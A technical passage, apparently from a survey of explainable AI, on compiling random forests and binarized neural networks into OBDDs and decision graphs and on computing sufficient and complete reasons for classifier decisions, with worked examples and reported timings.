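The formula (age at least 18 ∨ index at least 30) ∧ (age under 18 or at least 40 ∨ index at least 27) ∧ (age under 40 ∨ index at least 25) requires an index of at least 30 for ages under 18, at least 27 for ages from 18 to under 40, and at least 25 for ages 40 and over.

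No clause has two literals for the same feature, so one can compute the complete reason from this form in linear time. A single tree is therefore easy to explain, but explanation becomes difficult when a classifier combines the decisions of many trees.

### Counting votes with a sorting network

In a random forest, each tree votes for a class and the class with the most votes wins. The intervals for a feature now come from the thresholds of all the trees. Darwiche mentions forests in which this gives a feature thousands of values, and he prefers to treat such a feature as one variable rather than encode it with many binary variables.

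Murtovi, Schlüter and Steffen, in *An Efficient Compilation-Based Approach to Explaining Random Forests Through Decision Trees*, give a forest small enough to work through by hand. It has three trees with one test each, and the classes are renamed "yes" and "no" here. The first tree votes yes if x < 3, the second if y ≥ 3 and the third if x < 5. Call these three conditions A, B and C. The forest says yes if at least two of them hold:

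AB ∨ AC ∨ BC.

Listing the possible majorities does not work for larger forests, because with 100 trees there are about 10²⁹ ways to choose the 50 that vote yes. Ji and Darwiche avoid the list by using a sorting network, a fixed arrangement of comparators that puts any list of inputs in order. A comparator takes two values and returns the larger and the smaller. If the values are 1 for true and 0 for false, the larger is "a or b" and the smaller is "a and b", so an or-gate and an and-gate can implement a comparator. The network sorts the votes so that all the true values come first, which means the k-th output is true exactly when at least k inputs are true.

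The network needs a power of two as its number of inputs, so the small forest gets a fourth input that is always false. The computation has three steps:

1. Compare A with B, which gives A ∨ B and AB. Compare C with false, which gives C and false.
2. Compare the two larger results, which gives A ∨ B ∨ C and (A ∨ B)C. Compare the two smaller ones, which gives AB and false.
3. Compare the two in the middle, (A ∨ B)C and AB, which gives (A ∨ B)C ∨ AB and ABC.

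The sorted outputs are A ∨ B ∨ C, (A ∨ B)C ∨ AB, ABC and false. The second is the class formula for yes. Because x < 3 implies x < 5, this formula simplifies to A ∨ BC, so the forest outputs yes if x is below 3, or if x is below 5 and y is at least 3.

For 100 trees, the sorting network has 128 inputs and 1,471 comparators. In general, the circuit for one class has size O(S + nk·log²n), where n is the number of trees, k the number of classes and S the total size of the trees' own class formulas. Solver-based methods also encode the vote count as a formula, but they add variables that are not features, so the result is not a class formula.

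With three or more classes, the number of votes for a class no longer settles the decision. Ji and Darwiche give the example of ten trees that split 4–3–3 on one instance and 4–1–5 on another. The first class has four votes both times but wins only the first time. They therefore compare classes in pairs, using the fact that class i has at least as many votes as class j exactly when

votes(i) + (n − votes(j)) ≥ n.

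The left-hand side is the number of trees that vote for i plus the number that do not vote for j. A sorting network with 2n inputs can compute this sum, and its n-th output gives the result of the comparison. In the example, comparing the first class with the third gives 4 + 7 = 11 on the first instance, which meets the threshold, and 4 + 5 = 9 on the second, which does not. The formula for a class is the conjunction of its comparisons with all the other classes. A tied instance satisfies more than one class formula. Ties affected fewer than 1 per cent of instances in the experiments, and Ji and Darwiche broke them by ranking the classes.

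### How fast the plain circuits are

The main comparison covers 19 public data sets and forests of 15 to 100 trees with a depth of at most 4. Compiling all the classes of a forest took at most 7.11 seconds, for "ecoli" with 100 trees, five classes and 83,106 circuit nodes. With 1,000 trees per forest, the largest circuits were for "segment", which has seven classes and therefore needs 42 pairwise comparisons. They had 3,837,629 nodes and took 323.9 seconds to compile.

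The circuits were compared with algebraic decision diagrams, which resemble OBDDs but have class labels at their terminal nodes. For the ecoli data set, the diagram had 1,109,022 nodes and took 3,297 seconds. The plain circuits were smaller than the diagrams on 15 of the 19 data sets. The other four were simple data sets on which the diagrams were smaller, sometimes by a wide margin, with 15 nodes against 4,100 in one case.

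Ji and Darwiche took the times and sizes for the decision-diagram method from Murtovi and colleagues rather than running the method themselves. They matched the number and depth of the trees but trained their own forests. The gap between seven seconds and almost an hour is too large for different machines to explain. Part of it arises because the plain circuit takes less computation to build. Building it only requires connecting the trees' formulas, while building a decision diagram requires working out the vote on every path.

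Murtovi and colleagues' own method combines the trees' votes by attaching a copy of the second tree to each leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to each leaf of the result, and so on. For n trees with m leaves each, this would produce mⁿ leaves. They reduce this number by sharing identical parts, skipping tests whose outcome is already known, and stopping once a class cannot lose its lead. On the same data sets, the method was on average 13.2 times as fast as the algebraic diagrams, but its results were about three times as large.

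### Why reasons need a costlier form

A sorting network combines trees that test the same features, so its or-gates are usually not or-decomposable. Suppose one tree votes yes if x < 5 and another if x ≥ 3. The or-gate "x < 5 or x ≥ 3" is always true, but each input can be false on its own, so a procedure that checks the inputs one by one would wrongly report that the gate can be false. The linear-time method for computing complete reasons fails on such gates for the same reason.

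Ji and Darwiche solve this by building decision graphs, which are decision trees whose branches may share nodes. Their graphs satisfy a condition called weak test-once, which lets a path test a feature again, but only to distinguish values that are still possible at that point. This is looser than the simplest safe condition, which is that no path tests the same feature twice.

The small forest shows the difference. Its decision graph first tests whether x is below 3 and returns yes if it is. Otherwise it tests y and returns no if y is below 3. If y is at least 3, it tests x again to separate "from 3 up to 5" from "5 or more". Separating "below 5" from "5 or more" would have broken the condition, because "below 5" includes values below 3, which the first test has already excluded.

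To build these graphs, the compiler first turns every tree into a decision graph with the outputs true and false. It then runs the same sorting network, but each comparator now combines two graphs into one. The combining procedure traverses both graphs together, as in the standard algorithm for OBDDs. It also tracks the values each feature can still take and removes every branch that contradicts them.

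This record makes the step computationally demanding. A stored result can be reused only if the earlier tests left the same possible values for the features that still matter, so two paths that reach the same pair of nodes with different histories may need separate copies. Ji and Darwiche have no useful bound on these demands, so they measure them. The table gives averages per class for eight of the 19 data sets.

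| Data set | Features | Trees | Nodes, plain circuit | Time, plain circuit | Nodes, weak test-once | Time, weak test-once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wine-recog | 13 | 25 | 1,576 | 0.1 s | 2,560,011 | 3,155 s |
| ann-thyroid | 21 | 100 | 9,407 | 0.7 s | 293,176 | 2,228 s |
| appendicitis | 7 | 100 | 2,298 | 0.1 s | 310,011 | 2,056 s |
| ionosphere | 34 | 16 | 288 | 0.1 s | 581,795 | 455 s |
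| waveform-21 | 21 | 9 | 551 | 0.1 s | 341,053 | 156 s |
| banknote | 4 | 100 | 3,080 | 0.1 s | 1,783 | 14 s |
| iris | 4 | 100 | 8,851 | 0.7 s | 119 | 4 s |
| threeOf9 | 9 | 100 | 2,355 | 0.1 s | 39 | 1 s |

Compiling the wine forest for all three classes takes about 2.6 hours, although the model has only 25 shallow trees. The number of trees is a poor predictor of how hard a forest is to compile. Nine trees over the 21 waveform features produce a far larger graph than 100 trees over the four iris features. On five data sets, the tractable form is smaller than the plain circuit because the 100 trees together compute a simple function and the decision graph removes the repetition.

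Twelve of the 19 forests in this experiment had at least 50 trees. The 1,000-tree result applies only to plain circuits, so it doesn't show that this method can compute reasons for forests of that size.

For forests with more than two classes, the compiler can leave the comparisons with the rival classes as separate graphs joined by "and", since the linear-time method still works on them. Questions about one particular alternative class require a single merged graph. Merging took up to 125 more seconds per class but made the result smaller on all seven data sets with more than two classes.

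### One neuron as an OBDD

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. In a binary neural network, each input and output of a neuron takes one of two values. *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions*, a 2023 paper on compiling single neurons, uses the usual definition, in which a neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and returns 1 if the total is at least zero and −1 otherwise. Other work uses 1 and 0, which makes no difference to compilation.

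Like a naive Bayes classifier, such a neuron in effect compares a weighted sum with a threshold. For example, the admissions points scheme from the first section is a neuron with weights 2, 2, 1 and 1 and a bias of −4.

The compiler merges branches as it does for naive Bayes, but uses the partial sum instead of the odds. For the points scheme, this produces the same five-node OBDD as before.

The earlier limit on diagram size for whole-number weights also applies to weights with three decimal places, because multiplying them by 1,000 turns them into whole numbers. With 25 inputs and weights between −1 and 1, a level then has at most 50,001 different sums. Each further decimal place multiplies this bound by about ten, so the method is fast only when the weights have few digits.

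In binarized networks the weights are also restricted to 1 and −1, so a neuron only counts how many inputs agree in sign with their weights. With weights 1, −1 and 1 and no bias, it returns 1 when at least two of the three statements "x₁ is positive", "x₂ is negative" and "x₃ is positive" are true. This is the same majority function as in the forest of three trees. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) bases its compiler on such counts, and *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks*, by the same authors, develops the compiler further. The number of nodes in an OBDD for "at least k of n" is proportional to k(n − k). Even for a neuron that reads 784 pixels and returns 1 when at least half of them agree with their weights, this is only about 154,000 nodes.

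### Combining the neurons

A network becomes a single OBDD by substitution. Suppose one hidden neuron computes "W or G", another computes "W and G", and the output neuron returns yes when the first is on and the second is off. The output neuron's diagram tests the two hidden neurons. Replacing each test with the corresponding hidden neuron's diagram gives an OBDD over W and G alone, which returns yes if exactly one of them is positive. This OBDD has three nodes, and no single neuron can compute the same function.

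Each replacement combines whole diagrams, and the result can be nearly as large as the product of their sizes. In *Towards a Partial Coverage of Neural Network Explanations Using Approximation Networks* (January 2026), Brassart and Simon timed the procedure on networks with one hidden layer and one output. The first row of times is for networks with 10 hidden neurons and a varying number of inputs, and the second is for networks with 15 inputs and a varying number of hidden neurons.

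| Number varied | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 0.018 s | 0.18 s | 3.54 s | 102.5 s | 2,693 s |
| Hidden neurons | 0.80 s | 3.39 s | 18.4 s | 115.3 s | 956.8 s |

From ten inputs onward, adding five inputs multiplies the compilation time by 20 to 29. The number of instances grows by a factor of 32, so compilation time grows almost as fast as the time needed to enumerate them all. Compiling a network with 25 inputs and ten hidden neurons takes 45 minutes, while a computer can run it on all 33.5 million instances in much less time. At these sizes, the benefit of compilation is that it produces a diagram that can be used to answer questions about the network.

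The second row shows how much of the time is spent on the intermediate steps. With fifteen inputs there are only 32,768 possible instances, regardless of the number of hidden neurons, yet the time rises to 16 minutes.

Brassart and Simon's networks use a smooth activation function during training and a step function for compilation. The circuit exactly represents the step-function network, which may disagree with the trained network on some instances.

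### How far whole networks can be compiled

Zhang and colleagues' compiler works on whole layers. It represents each neuron as a count and each class as a conjunction of comparisons with the other classes, much like the vote comparison for forests. Before compiling a layer, it computes which combinations of values the previous layer can produce. A layer of 25 neurons has 2²⁵ conceivable outputs, but if the network has only 16 inputs, at most 2¹⁶ of them can occur.

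They trained networks to recognize the ten handwritten digits of the MNIST data set, after shrinking the images and turning them black and white. These are the five networks that they tried to compile for every possible image:

| Pixels | Neurons in each layer | Accuracy | Nodes, all ten classes | Time, sequential | Time, 39 parallel workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 25, 20, 10 | 14.9% | 16,834 | 1.2 s | 0.3 s |
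| 16 | 64, 32, 20, 10 | 25.1% | 19,535 | 31 s | 1 s |
| 25 | 25, 25, 20, 10 | 33.7% | 5,071,376 | 425 s | 13 s |
| 36 | 15, 10, 10 | 27.1% | 153,448,311 | 3 hours | 111 s |
| 64 | 10, 10 | 49.2% | not finished | over 8 hours | over 8 hours |

Guessing would be right about 10 per cent of the time, so none of the compiled networks is a useful digit reader. Zhang and colleagues included them to test the compiler. Their more accurate networks, which read 100 to 784 pixels and reach 71 to 87 per cent accuracy on the same task, were too large to compile in full. The size of the final diagrams depends strongly on the number of pixels. The second network has more than twice as many neurons as the first, but its diagrams are only 16 per cent larger.

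Larger networks can be compiled if the circuit only has to be correct near one image. Zhang and colleagues fix an image and a number r, and compile the network's decisions for all images that differ from it in at most r pixels. With r = 5, compiling a network with 784 inputs, four hidden layers of 50 neurons and 87 per cent accuracy took 272 seconds on average with 39 workers. The width of the layers matters more than their number. For a network with the same number of inputs but one hidden layer of 100 neurons, compilation ran out of time or memory on eight of ten images.

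Such a region contains about 2.5 × 10¹² of the roughly 10²³⁶ possible images. An explanation computed from the circuit holds only within the region, so a set of pixels may be sufficient for the decision when at most five pixels change, but not when more do.

### Learning the diagram by asking questions

An older method for regions treats the network as a black box. It adapts Dana Angluin's algorithm for learning a finite automaton, a simple machine that recognizes strings, from two kinds of question. A membership question is how the network classifies one input, which the method answers by running the network. An equivalence question is whether the current diagram agrees with the network on the whole region. To answer it, the method uses a SAT solver, a program that searches for an assignment satisfying a logical formula. The solver either confirms that they agree or returns an input on which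 they differ. The method uses that input to correct the diagram, then checks again.

The effort depends on the size of the finished diagram, so large intermediate diagrams are not a problem, but it is still considerable. According to Zhang and colleagues, a diagram with n nodes over m inputs requires n equivalence questions and 6n² + n·log m membership questions, and each equivalence question is an NP-complete problem.

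They compared the two methods on a network that the learning method's developers had used. The network has 64 inputs and five hidden neurons and tells the digits 0 and 8 apart with 94 per cent accuracy. The hardest of the three test images was a smiling face, which the network classifies as a 0.

| Pixels that may change | Nodes, learning | Time, learning | Nodes, direct | Time, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
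| 2 | 258 | 29 s | 499 | 0.01 s |
| 3 | 1,437 | 430 s | 1,621 | 0.02 s |
| 4 | 6,048 | 3,481 s | 5,875 | 0.04 s |
| 5 | 12,297 | 25,645 s | 13,127 | 0.09 s |
| 6 | not finished | over 8 hours | 31,067 | 0.25 s |

The two diagrams differ in size because they treat images outside the region differently. The direct diagram rejects all of them, while the learned one may give any answer. Learning the 12,297-node diagram can take about 900 million membership questions by the formula above, which helps explain the seven hours. Direct compilation has the advantage of using the weights, which the learner does not use.

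### Training a model that is partly compilable

Because compiling a full network is usually infeasible, Brassart and Simon change the model instead. They train several small networks alongside a large one, and the combined model outputs yes if any of them does. When a small network outputs yes, its OBDD is enough to explain the decision, because any set of features that guarantees its output also guarantees the whole model's. That set may be larger than necessary, since the other networks might output yes with fewer features fixed. If only the large network outputs yes, the model flags that it cannot explain the decision formally. The method does not yet cover negative decisions.

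Brassart and Simon report that on some benchmarks the small networks cover more than 94 per cent of the decisions without a loss of accuracy. In a preliminary test on a diabetes data set, with three small networks trained before the large one, the small networks accounted for 89 per cent of the model's coverage of positive cases, but they also misclassified 27 per cent of the negative cases as positive. The large network cannot correct these errors, so they penalize false positives more heavily when training the small networks. A stronger penalty makes the small networks' positive classifications more reliable but leaves more decisions to the large network. At the highest penalty tested, the model classified almost everyone as negative.

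## Computing sufficient reasons and the complete reason

One can use a compiled circuit to work out which parts of an instance fixed the decision. The classifier admits the university applicant with all four features positive, and work experience and good grades (WG) alone guarantee the admission. WG is a sufficient reason, meaning a minimal part of the instance that fixes the decision whatever the other features are. WFE and FEG are also sufficient reasons. They are longer than WG, but each stops guaranteeing admission if any literal is removed.

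Shih and colleagues introduced sufficient reasons in 2018 under the name PI-explanations, and other researchers call them abductive explanations. With binary features, the sufficient reasons for a decision are the class formula's prime implicants that are true of the instance. For a rejected applicant, the class formula is the one for rejection. The complete reason is the disjunction of all the sufficient reasons.

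| W F E G | Decision | Sufficient reasons | Complete reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + + + | admit | WG, WFE, FEG | WG ∨ WFE ∨ FEG |
| + − − + | admit | WG | WG |
| − + + + | admit | FEG | FEG |
| − − − + | reject | ¬W¬F, ¬W¬E | ¬W(¬F ∨ ¬E) |
| + + − − | reject | ¬E¬G | ¬E¬G |

*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) introduced the complete reason, which is the weakest condition that guarantees an instance's class and can be built from the instance's own literals with "and" and "or". Darwiche explains that without the restriction to the instance's literals, the weakest condition would be the class formula itself, and every admitted applicant would get the same explanation. For the applicant with every feature positive, the complete reason still equals the class formula, because that formula contains no negated features. For the + − − + applicant, it is only WG.

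Complete reasons also distinguish applicants who got the same decision for different reasons. The classifier also admits the + + + − applicant, who does not satisfy WG. Darwiche and Hirth prove that in that case no sufficient reason for the second decision is part of the first instance. They describe the complete reason as a necessary and sufficient condition for explaining a decision. The condition is necessary for explaining the decision on one instance, not for belonging to the class, as the + + + − applicant shows.

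### Minimum-cardinality explanations

Shih and colleagues defined a second kind of explanation, the minimum-cardinality explanation. For a positive decision, this is another positive instance, obtained by switching as many positive features as possible to negative. For the applicant with every feature positive, it is + − − +, which corresponds to the reason WG. No minimum-cardinality explanation corresponds to the longer reasons WFE and FEG.

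The two kinds of explanation differ more when the classifier is not monotone. Shih and colleagues compiled a naive Bayes classifier into an OBDD with 630 nodes. The classifier predicts the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes, with 91 per cent accuracy. It correctly classified one member, who had voted yes seven times, as a Republican. This decision has five minimum-cardinality explanations, each with only three yes-votes. One of them shows that the member could have reversed four particular yes-votes and still been classified as a Republican. This does not guarantee that the decision would stay the same if the member reversed only two of those four votes.

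A sufficient reason guarantees the decision however the other votes change, so it usually has to include more votes. The same decision has 30 sufficient reasons. The two shortest contain nine votes each, and one of them consists of four yes-votes and five no-votes. Across all the classifier's possible decisions, there are 506 different sufficient reasons, each with 9 to 13 votes.

### An algorithm based on covers

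To compute sufficient reasons, Shih and colleagues adapted Coudert and Madre's 1993 algorithm for prime implicants. The algorithm picks a feature X and solves three smaller problems. The prime implicants that do not mention X are those of (f | X) ∧ (f | ¬X), where f is the class formula and the bar stands for conditioning. Those that contain X come from f | X, and those that contain ¬X come from f | ¬X. The algorithm removes from the last two groups any that the first group already covers, and stores the result in a diagram with three branches per feature: positive, negative and absent.

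To explain a single instance, the adapted version skips the branch for the value the instance does not have. On four data sets, this made the computation 1.4 to 2.6 times as fast and the diagrams about 4 to 15 times smaller. For the voting data, the average diagram shrank from 2,144 nodes to 139.

Darwiche and Hirth object that the original algorithm computes prime implicant covers. A cover is a set of prime implicants whose disjunction is equivalent to the formula, and it need not contain all of them. Their example is the formula

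(X ∧ Z) ∨ (Y ∧ ¬Z).

The formula (X ∧ Z) ∨ (Y ∧ ¬Z) has a third prime implicant, X ∧ Y, because the formula is true whenever X and Y are both true, whatever the value of Z. A cover can omit X ∧ Y, since the disjunction of the other two prime implicants is equivalent to the formula. The instance in which X, Y and Z are all true has two sufficient reasons, X ∧ Z and X ∧ Y, and an algorithm based on covers may miss the second.

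The omission matters for any question about all the reasons. If Z were a protected feature, XZ alone would suggest that the decision depends on it, while XY proves that it does not. Darwiche and Hirth say they know of no bound on the algorithm's running time.

### Consensus, then filtering

Their own method computes the complete reason first and leaves the individual reasons for later. It starts from an OBDD or a Decision-DNNF for the class that the instance belongs to. Each test of a feature X in such a circuit is an or-gate with the inputs X ∧ μ and ¬X ∧ ν, where μ and ν are the circuits below the positive and the negative branch. The method has two steps:

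1. **Consensus.** Add a third input, μ ∧ ν, to each of these or-gates.
2. **Filtering.** Replace every literal that is false of the instance with the constant "false".

Consensus does not change the classifier's decisions. If μ and ν are both true, the original gate is true whatever the value of X, so the added input never makes the gate true in a new case. But it allows the gate to be satisfied without mentioning X, which matters once filtering deletes literals.

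For example, the five-node OBDD for admissions tests W, then G, then F and E if W and G disagree. For the applicant with all four features positive, filtering deletes every negated literal. The table gives the formula left at each node, with the constants simplified away.

| Node | Filtering alone | Consensus, then filtering |
|---|---|---|
| E | E | E |
| F | FE | FE |
| G, if W is positive | G | G ∨ FE |
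| G, if W is negative | GFE | GFE |
| W (root) | WG | WG ∨ WFE ∨ FEG |

At the node in the third row, the original gate is G ∨ (¬G ∧ FE). Passing the exam on a first application is enough here even with poor grades, but the circuit expresses this only in combination with ¬G. Filtering alone deletes the input ¬G ∧ FE and leaves G. If consensus is applied first, it adds "true ∧ FE", which remains after filtering because it does not contain ¬G. At the root, consensus likewise adds (G ∨ FE) ∧ GFE, which simplifies to FEG. All three reasons remain with the consensus step, whereas filtering alone leaves only WG.

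Leaving out consensus can also make a reason too long. For the − + + + applicant, filtering alone gives ¬WFEG, which wrongly implies that a lack of work experience contributed to the admission. With consensus, the result is FEG.

Both steps visit each gate once, so they take linear time. Darwiche and Hirth call the result a reason circuit and prove that its prime implicants are exactly the sufficient reasons for the decision. Explaining a rejection takes the same steps, applied to a circuit for the rejected class. For a Decision-DNNF, this circuit may need to be compiled separately.

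A reason circuit can be far smaller than the list of reasons it represents. Suppose a classifier has 20 pairs of features and outputs yes if at least one feature in every pair is positive. Its OBDD has 40 nodes. For an instance with every feature positive, each sufficient reason consists of one feature from each pair, so there are 2²⁰ reasons, or more than a million. The reason circuit has only a few gates per pair.

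### Questions that a reason circuit makes easy

After filtering, every literal in the circuit is true of the instance, so no feature appears both negated and unnegated. The circuit is therefore monotone, meaning that changing a feature to its value in the instance can make the output true but never false.

This makes it simple to test whether part of the instance fixes the decision. One sets the literals in that part to true and all others to false, then evaluates the circuit once. If the output is true, it stays true whatever the remaining features are. For the applicant with every feature positive, WF gives false and WFE gives true. Similarly, a literal belongs to every sufficient reason if the output is false when that literal is set to false and all others to true. For the same applicant, setting W to false leaves FEG true, so work experience is not in every reason.

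Darwiche and Hirth show that one can negate a reason circuit, condition it, or remove a feature from it in linear time. They test decisions for bias by removing features. The prime implicates of the complete reason identify changes that can overturn the decision.

The circuit also makes some everyday explanations precise. A decision is made "because τ" if τ is its only sufficient reason. The 2020 paper required τ to be the complete reason, and *On the (Complete) Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2022) reworded the definition without changing what it covers. The classifier admits the + − − + applicant because of work experience and good grades. No "because" statement is true of the applicant with every feature positive, since that decision has three sufficient reasons. Checking a statement means testing whether τ fixes the decision and whether each literal in τ belongs to every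 sufficient reason, which takes time proportional to the size of the circuit times the length of τ.

Statements of the form "even if ... because" concern a changed instance. One changes some of the original values and computes the complete reason for the new decision. The statement is true if that complete reason is a single term τ that is also part of the original instance. The classifier would admit the applicant with every feature positive

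- even without work experience, because of FEG;
- even with poor grades, because of WFE;
- even with a failed exam, because of WG.

The definition is stricter than ordinary usage. The classifier rejects the + + − − applicant because of the failed exam and poor grades. It would also reject the applicant if they had no work experience, and one might say it does so "for the same reason". But that changed instance has three sufficient reasons, ¬W¬E, ¬W¬G and ¬E¬G, so no "even if ... because" statement applies to it.

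A decision can also stay the same after a change, but for an entirely new reason. Suppose a classifier outputs yes when two medical tests agree, and a patient tests positive on both. If both tests were negative, the output would still be yes, but the only sufficient reason would be that both are negative. That reason isn't part of the original instance, so again no such statement is true.

### Literal quantification

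Darwiche and Marquis (2021), in *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI*, treat the complete reason as the result of a more general logical operation. To quantify a variable means to eliminate it from a formula. Universal quantification, which George Boole already used in 1854, keeps the cases in which the formula is true for both values of the variable:

∀X·Δ = (Δ | X) ∧ (Δ | ¬X).

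For the admissions formula and work experience, this gives (G ∨ FE) ∧ FEG, which simplifies to FEG. The applicants who satisfy FEG are those the classifier admits with or without work experience.

Darwiche and Marquis introduced a version that applies to one literal. For a literal x of a binary feature, the definition is

∀x·Δ = (Δ | x) ∧ (x ∨ (Δ | ¬x)).

If x is true in an instance, the instance satisfies the new formula exactly when it satisfies Δ. If x is false, the instance must satisfy Δ both as it stands and after x is made true. The operation therefore removes the instances that belong to the class only because x is false. Darwiche and Marquis interpret universal quantification as selecting instances, whereas AI researchers have long interpreted existential quantification as forgetting information.

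Quantifying all the literals of an instance from its class formula, in any order, gives the complete reason. For the − + + + applicant one can start with ¬W:

∀¬W·Δ = FEG ∧ (¬W ∨ G ∨ FE) = FEG.

Quantifying F, E and G changes nothing further, because FEG does not depend on any of them being negative.

Consensus and filtering are a special case. Applying the definition to the circuit for a test of X, when X is true of the instance, gives

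∀X·((X ∧ μ) ∨ (¬X ∧ ν)) = μ ∧ (X ∨ ν) = (X ∧ μ) ∨ (μ ∧ ν).

The right-hand side is what remains of the gate after consensus adds μ ∧ ν and filtering deletes ¬X ∧ ν.

The general form also shows why or-decomposability matters. One can always quantify the inputs of an and-gate separately. For an or-gate, this is safe if the inputs share no features. When a circuit is or-decomposable, one can therefore push the operation all the way down to the single literals, where it keeps those that are true of the instance and turns the others into "false". Filtering alone is then enough. For the + − − + applicant, it turns the product of five clauses

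(W ∨ F)(W ∨ E)(W ∨ G)(F ∨ G)(E ∨ G)

into W · W · (W ∨ G) · G · G, which is WG.

If the inputs of an or-gate share a feature, the shortcut can fail, as it does on the plain circuits for random forests. In Darwiche and Hirth's example, both inputs of (X ∧ Z) ∨ (Y ∧ ¬Z) contain Z, and filtering for the instance X, Y, Z leaves only XZ. The equivalent form (X ∨ ¬Z)(Y ∨ Z) is or-decomposable, and filtering it gives X(Y ∨ Z), which expands to both reasons, XY and XZ.

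For a feature with more than two values, the definition has one factor of the form x ∨ (Δ | x′) for every other value x′. On an or-decomposable circuit, one then replaces each literal that allows the instance's value with that value alone. In one of Darwiche's examples, the class formula is

(X is 2 or 3) ∧ (X is 2, or Y is 2 or 3) ∧ (Y is 2 or 3, or Z is 1).

For the instance with X = 2, Y = 2 and Z = 1, the complete reason is "X is 2, and Y is 2 or Z is 1".

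This replacement can discard useful information. Darwiche considers a 42-year-old patient with a body mass index of 28, whom the decision tree over age and index classifies as "yes". The complete reason is "age at least 40 and index from 27 up to 30", which only restates the patient's intervals. The general reason, which may mention sets of values, is "age at least 18 and index at least 27, or age at least 40 and index at least 25". It shows how much either number could vary without changing the decision. With binary features, the complete reason and the general reason are the same.

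### Finding one reason

Finding one sufficient reason does not require a reason circuit. One procedure starts with the whole instance and goes through the features one at a time, dropping a feature if the remaining ones still guarantee the decision. The features left at the end form a sufficient reason. *Efficient Explanations for Knowledge Compilation Languages* (Huang, Izza and colleagues, 2021) proves that this procedure runs in polynomial time on any form of circuit that supports fast conditioning and fast tests of whether a circuit can be true and whether it is always true. OBDDs, SDDs and d-DNNFs all qualify. An earlier result by Audemard, Koriche and Marquis also required fast forgetting, and its combination of conditions excluded all three forms.

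The procedure also avoids the problem of negating a d-DNNF, because it uses the same circuit for both classes. Once the remaining features are fixed, for a positive decision it checks whether the circuit is always true, and for a negative decision it checks whether the circuit can be true at all.

Huang and colleagues use a small circuit that outputs yes when x₄ is true and at least one of x₂ and x₃ is true. It outputs no when all four features are false. If the procedure tests the features in order from x₁ to x₄, it drops the first three and ends with the reason "x₄ is false". In the opposite order, it drops x₄ first and ends with "x₂ and x₃ are false". Both are sufficient reasons, so the order determines which one the user sees.

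### Finding a shortest reason

The order in which literals are dropped can also affect the length of the reason. For the applicant with every feature positive, dropping W first leads to FEG, although WG is a shorter reason. Neither stays sufficient if a literal is dropped, so the procedure cannot get from one to the other.

Finding a shortest reason is much harder in general. Darwiche and Hirth's 2022 survey of complexity results reports that finding one is hard even for decision trees, the simplest classifiers considered so far. Monotone classifiers are an exception. Shih and colleagues prove that their minimum-cardinality explanations coincide with the shortest sufficient reasons for these classifiers, and they compute the explanations from an OBDD in linear time.

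For the applicant with every feature positive, the number of positive literals required is computed at each node of the OBDD. It is one for the E node, two for the F node, one for the G node below a positive W and three for the G node below a negative W. At the root, using W requires one further literal, for a total of two, while omitting W requires three. The minimum is therefore two, which corresponds to WG.

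Every reason circuit is monotone, which makes it easy to recognise a sufficient reason but not to find the shortest. The same calculation can fail on a reason circuit because it adds the counts at an and-gate, which is correct only if the inputs share no literals. Consensus creates and-gates whose inputs do share literals. In the admissions example, the new gate at the root joins G ∨ FE, which needs one literal, to GFE, which needs three. The sum is four, but three literals are enough because GFE already contains G.

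### Listing all reasons

Darwiche and Hirth list every sufficient reason by working upward through the circuit and keeping a list of reasons at each node. At an and-gate, they combine every reason from one input with every reason from the other. At a test of X, they combine the lists from both branches in the same way, then add the reasons from the branch that the instance follows, each extended by the instance's literal for X. They then delete any term that contains a shorter one.

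For the applicant with every feature positive, the G node below a positive W has two reasons in its list, G and FE, and the other G node has only GFE. Combining the two lists at the root gives GFE. Adding W to each reason in the first list gives WG and WFE.

The same list can also be reached through philosophical logic. In a tradition that goes back to Aristotle and Bolzano, some explanations are proofs whose premises are the reasons why the conclusion is true. Logicians have used this idea to develop a proof system that breaks a class formula down into literals and can start deep inside the formula. It yields exactly the sufficient reasons, including the XY that a cover may omit. This agreement supports Darwiche and Hirth's definition, because the logicians had introduced the system's main features for philosophical purposes. The computational difficulty remains, because the system copies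 the rest of the formula each time it splits a subformula in two. A proof can therefore become exponentially larger than the original formula.

A decision can have exponentially many sufficient reasons, so no method can list them all in time polynomial in the size of the circuit in every case. A fairer standard is output-polynomial time, which lets the running time also grow polynomially with the length of the list. de Colnet and Marquis (2023), in *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits*, found that listing the prime implicants of the whole class formula meets this standard. Their algorithm can produce the first k prime implicants in time polynomial in k and the size of the circuit, so a user can stop at any point.

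Sufficient reasons are only some of these prime implicants, yet they appear to be harder to list. When an algorithm collects all prime implicants from the bottom of the circuit upward, no node's list is longer than the final one, so the intermediate work stays in proportion to the result. With sufficient reasons, an intermediate list can be longer than the final one. For example, the − + + + applicant has only one sufficient reason, FEG, but the node below a positive W has two, G and FE.

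The difference can be very large. For example, we can add a feature X to the classifier with 20 pairs of features. If X is positive, the classifier applies the same rule as before, and if X is negative, it requires the first feature of every pair to be positive. For an instance in which X is negative and everything else is positive, the only sufficient reason consists of the 20 first features. Darwiche and Hirth's procedure still builds a list of more than a million reasons for the branch where X is positive, then discards nearly all of them.

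De Colnet and Marquis give evidence that the difficulty is not specific to this procedure by relating it to hypergraph transversals. A hypergraph is a collection of sets, and a transversal is a set that contains at least one element from each of them. The five clauses of the admissions formula form a hypergraph if we treat each clause as a set, so that W ∨ F becomes {W, F}. Its minimal transversals are {W, G}, {W, F, E} and {F, E, G}, which are the three sufficient reasons for admitting the applicant with every feature positive.

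A 2023 paper proves that an output-polynomial method for listing sufficient reasons, from either OBDDs or decision trees, would provide one for listing minimal transversals, whose existence was a long-standing open question at the time. The paper also describes a partial solution for decision trees. It writes the complete reason as a conjunction of clauses in polynomial time, then applies a known algorithm that lists the sufficient reasons in quasi-polynomial time, which grows only slightly faster than polynomial time.

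Huang and colleagues give a more practical method for circuits that support their three operations. It calls an NP solver once for each explanation it lists. A single call can take exponential time in the worst case, but users receive the explanations one by one and can stop once they have enough.

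## Necessary reasons and contrastive explanations

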